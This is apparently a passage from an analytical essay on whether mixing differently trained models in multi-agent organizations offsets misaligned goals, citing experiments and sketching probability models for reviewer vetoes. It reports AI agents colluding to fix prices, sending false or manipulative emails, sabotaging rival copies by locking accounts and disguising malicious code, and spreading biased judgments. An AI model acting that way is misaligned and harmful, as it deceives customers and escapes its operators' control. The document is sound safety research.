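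Detecting a misaligned agent may also not be enough. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) planted one misaligned agent in teams playing a four-player cooking game, over 720 episodes. Robustness depended less on detection alone than on whether a single chat message identified both the misaligned agent and the problem.

### Wrong goals are rarely opposites

An estimate can only be too high or too low, but a goal can be wrong in many unrelated ways. If one model closes files too quickly, another flatters customers, and a third favours suppliers whose software is familiar from its training, these faults don't cancel out.

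Suppose five models each run a fifth of the N agents, and each model's agents push a different quantity by b per agent. Each quantity shifts by Nb/5, so the shifts add up to Nb. If harm is proportional to the size of a shift, the total harm is the same as if all the agents pushed one quantity. If harm grows with the square of the shift, the total is a fifth as large. Spreading wrong goals over several areas therefore helps when an organization can tolerate small deviations but not a large one.

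Real models seem to misbehave in different ways that don't offset each other. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails that agents sent while doing business. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 misbehaved, they mostly proposed collusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a mix of false claims, manipulation and collusion. Every model sent a misaligned email in at least half of its runs. A customer who pays a price that sellers colluded to fix gains nothing from another seller's false claims.

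Opposed goals can do more harm than a single wrong goal. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of one model the same software to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as a rival's. The goals came from the prompts, so identical weights did not prevent the conflict.

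The conflicts ended very differently depending on the model, with 120 runs for each. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, though sometimes only after one copy had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Opposed goals led first to sabotage, and any balance came from the agents' willingness to negotiate.

Competing agents can also find a common interest at someone else's expense. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same goods, each instructed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had none, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings. An organization that relies on rivalry between agents to protect its customers could lose that protection without any agent changing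 its goal.

Shen and colleagues ran the closest test of mixing good and bad aims, varying the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics. As that share grew, the organization's proposals became less ethical and their business value rose. The proposals roughly reflected the average of the agents' aims. The bad aims did not cancel out, since an organization with some bad agents still made less ethical proposals than one with none.

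### How much separate training runs differ

In the drift formula, mixing helps more when τ² is larger relative to μ². One reason to expect models' goals to differ is that the training rewards may fit several goals equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls such a training environment ambiguous. Something other than the reward then determines which goal a model learns. Separate runs may produce models with different goals if this is chance, but they will produce models with the same goal if it is a tendency common to all neural networks.

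McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, gave an early demonstration of how chance affects training. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and in random choices during training, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

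All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on a test that resembled the training data. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that ignores word order may conclude that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the general problem underspecification. Many models can look equally good, and the usual training and testing don't determine which one a developer gets.

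The 100 models varied widely between runs, but their errors on the swapped pairs could not cancel. The second sentence in each pair doesn't follow from the first, so a model can err only by accepting it. The models relied on the same shortcut to different degrees, and none made an opposite error to offset it. A developer could still test several runs and pick the best one, which may be more useful than pooling them.

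In experiments with newer models, an unwanted tendency similarly varies in strength but not in direction. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment described earlier, using twelve open models and two random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) for each. They scored alignment on a ten-point scale and measured how much worse each model scored than the same model fine-tuned on secure code.

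| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models didn't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein count three models as inconsistent because only one seed gave a significant result, yet all ten differences in the table have the same sign. Averaging two runs of Llama-3.1-70B would give a moderately misaligned model.

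*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports the same for an unintended side effect. Three runs of a training step meant to change the model's style each raised its rate of stereotyped answers, by 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points. Any average of these runs would still show an increase of at least 0.57 points.

Two further studies suggest why reruns agree on direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the base model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which prompts would bring out misaligned answers, and succeeded in all twelve settings tested. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried several learning schedules and found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned. But reruns of this kind start from one base model and use the same bad data, so they provide little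 evidence about models that different developers trained from scratch.

Whether separate pretraining runs differ more may depend on model size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models that differed only in their seeds. Their predictions grew apart early in training, then became more similar again in the larger models but not in the smallest. If goals behave like next-token predictions, which is uncertain, τ² will shrink as models grow.

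The most direct evidence on goals comes from a toy setting in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained 108 small agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent by placing pairs of objects, many of them new to it, in fresh mazes and recording which object it reached first.

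The results show both terms of the drift formula. Agents generally paid more attention to shape than to colour, and most of all to crosses, whatever their training history. Because they share this tendency, adding more agents of the same design wouldn't average it away. But goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Two developers who use the same tasks in a different order might therefore produce models with different goals.

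An operator can't rely on the developer's name to find such differences. In the study of business emails, average misconduct rates for different developers' models had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10 points among versions from the same developer. If each developer had five versions, as Anthropic did, chance alone would give their averages a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The data therefore show no difference between developers, and a company's next release may differ more from its last one than from a competitor's.

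### Mixed organizations in experiments

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of copies with mixed groups in three kinds of work. In one, a hiring test, four agents scored résumés over five rounds and read one another's assessments. For two rounds, one agent was instructed to favour or penalize applicants according to ethnic or gender stereotypes. The other agents' scores also became biased, and stayed biased after the instructions were removed.

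The bias also spread when the four agents ran on four different models and could read one another's reasoning. The drift formula assumes that each model's bias is independent of the others', but conversation can remove that independence even if the biases were independent after training.

Mixed groups had similar trouble in the other two tests. In programming, groups of copies had reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but some types of flaw became more common from round to round in code that the reviewers approved. Some types also became more common when one model wrote the code and a different one reviewed it, in all six pairings of three models. In peer review of scientific papers, the gap between the scores of favoured and disfavoured research areas widened. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that mixing models does not noticeably reduce these failures. But their agents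 all worked in rounds of discussion, so the result may not hold for agents that judge separately.

On questions with definite answers, mixed teams keep more variety even after they debate. When Bertalanič and Fortuna combined three model families, the ceiling on effective team size rose from 1.74 to 2.85 on GSM-Hard and from 1.18 to 1.86 on difficult multiple-choice questions. However, the agents' goals may not vary more just because their answers do.

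Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* is a rare comparison of whole populations. In its simulated societies, agents had to take certain actions to survive and could also commit crimes such as arson. Four societies each ran on a single model, and a fifth ran on a mixture of models. The Gemini 3 Flash society had 683 crimes in 15 days. According to Gizmodo, the Grok 4.1 Fast society had 183 in the four days before all its agents died, about the same daily rate. The mixed society had 352 crimes and the most political discord, with 37% of 59 proposals voted down.

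The mixture had fewer crimes than the Gemini society, but far more than zero. Emergence AI ran each set-up several times and says the numbers varied but the general pattern held. These figures come from one run each, so they can't show whether the mixture did better than its members' average.

Mixing models also worsens coordination in ordinary work. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams of three agents. All six scored lower on coordination than the average of same-model teams built from their members' models, by 3.3 percentage points overall. They mostly did better on tasks that needed no coordination, so the total scores of five of the six were within 0.8 points of the same-model average. Poorer coordination might also make it harder for agents with harmful goals to work together. The attackers in the Hugging Face incident were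 nearly all copies of one model and cooperated readily. But the benchmark didn't test harmful goals, and that incident had no mixed group for comparison.

### One well-checked model or several

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents built on the same few models will have the same failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases. An attacker who finds a text that subverts one copy can try it on all the others.

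Anthropic adds that copies in similar situations make the same choices even when nothing is wrong with any of them. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another, agents competing for limited computing capacity all flooded the system with job requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

The case for a single model is mostly practical. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) regards reliance on one model as a risk, but acknowledges that standardizing makes a system more predictable and easier to maintain. The essay on fully automated firms discussed at the beginning presents the coherence of a company run by copies as a strength. A single model also gives safety testers only one set of weights to examine, and is safer where one misaligned agent is enough to cause a disaster.

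Testing could also change which option is safer. Suppose an operator can either test one model thoroughly or test five models lightly, which leaves each of the five with a 10% risk. If harm requires a majority and half the risk is shared, the five have a 5.1% chance of failure. The single model is then safer if thorough testing cuts its risk from 10% to below 5.1%. If the five models' risks are independent, testing would have to cut it to below 0.9%. Neither the effect of testing nor the shared part of the risk is known for the goals of commercial models.

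Thorough testing would also have to include teams. Of the models Srinivasan and colleagues tested, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between single agents and teams on one task and the smallest on another. An operator who tested the model only by itself, or on only one of those tasks, could badly misjudge how an organization of its copies would behave.

An operator can also combine the two approaches by running most of the work on one model and giving a differently trained one a veto over dangerous actions. If each model has a 10% risk of being misaligned, the chance that both are misaligned is 1% if the risks are independent and 5.3% if half the risk is shared. If the reviewer is a copy of the first model, the chance is 10%. The reviewer would also block some useful work by mistake.

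Such a reviewer offers less protection if it fails in the same situations as the model it reviews. Tieman and Markou recommend measuring how the models' behaviour is related and checking that measure against the failure that matters. An insurer, for example, could give both models claims that reward a quick but unfair rejection and count how often the reviewer approves the unfair rejections.
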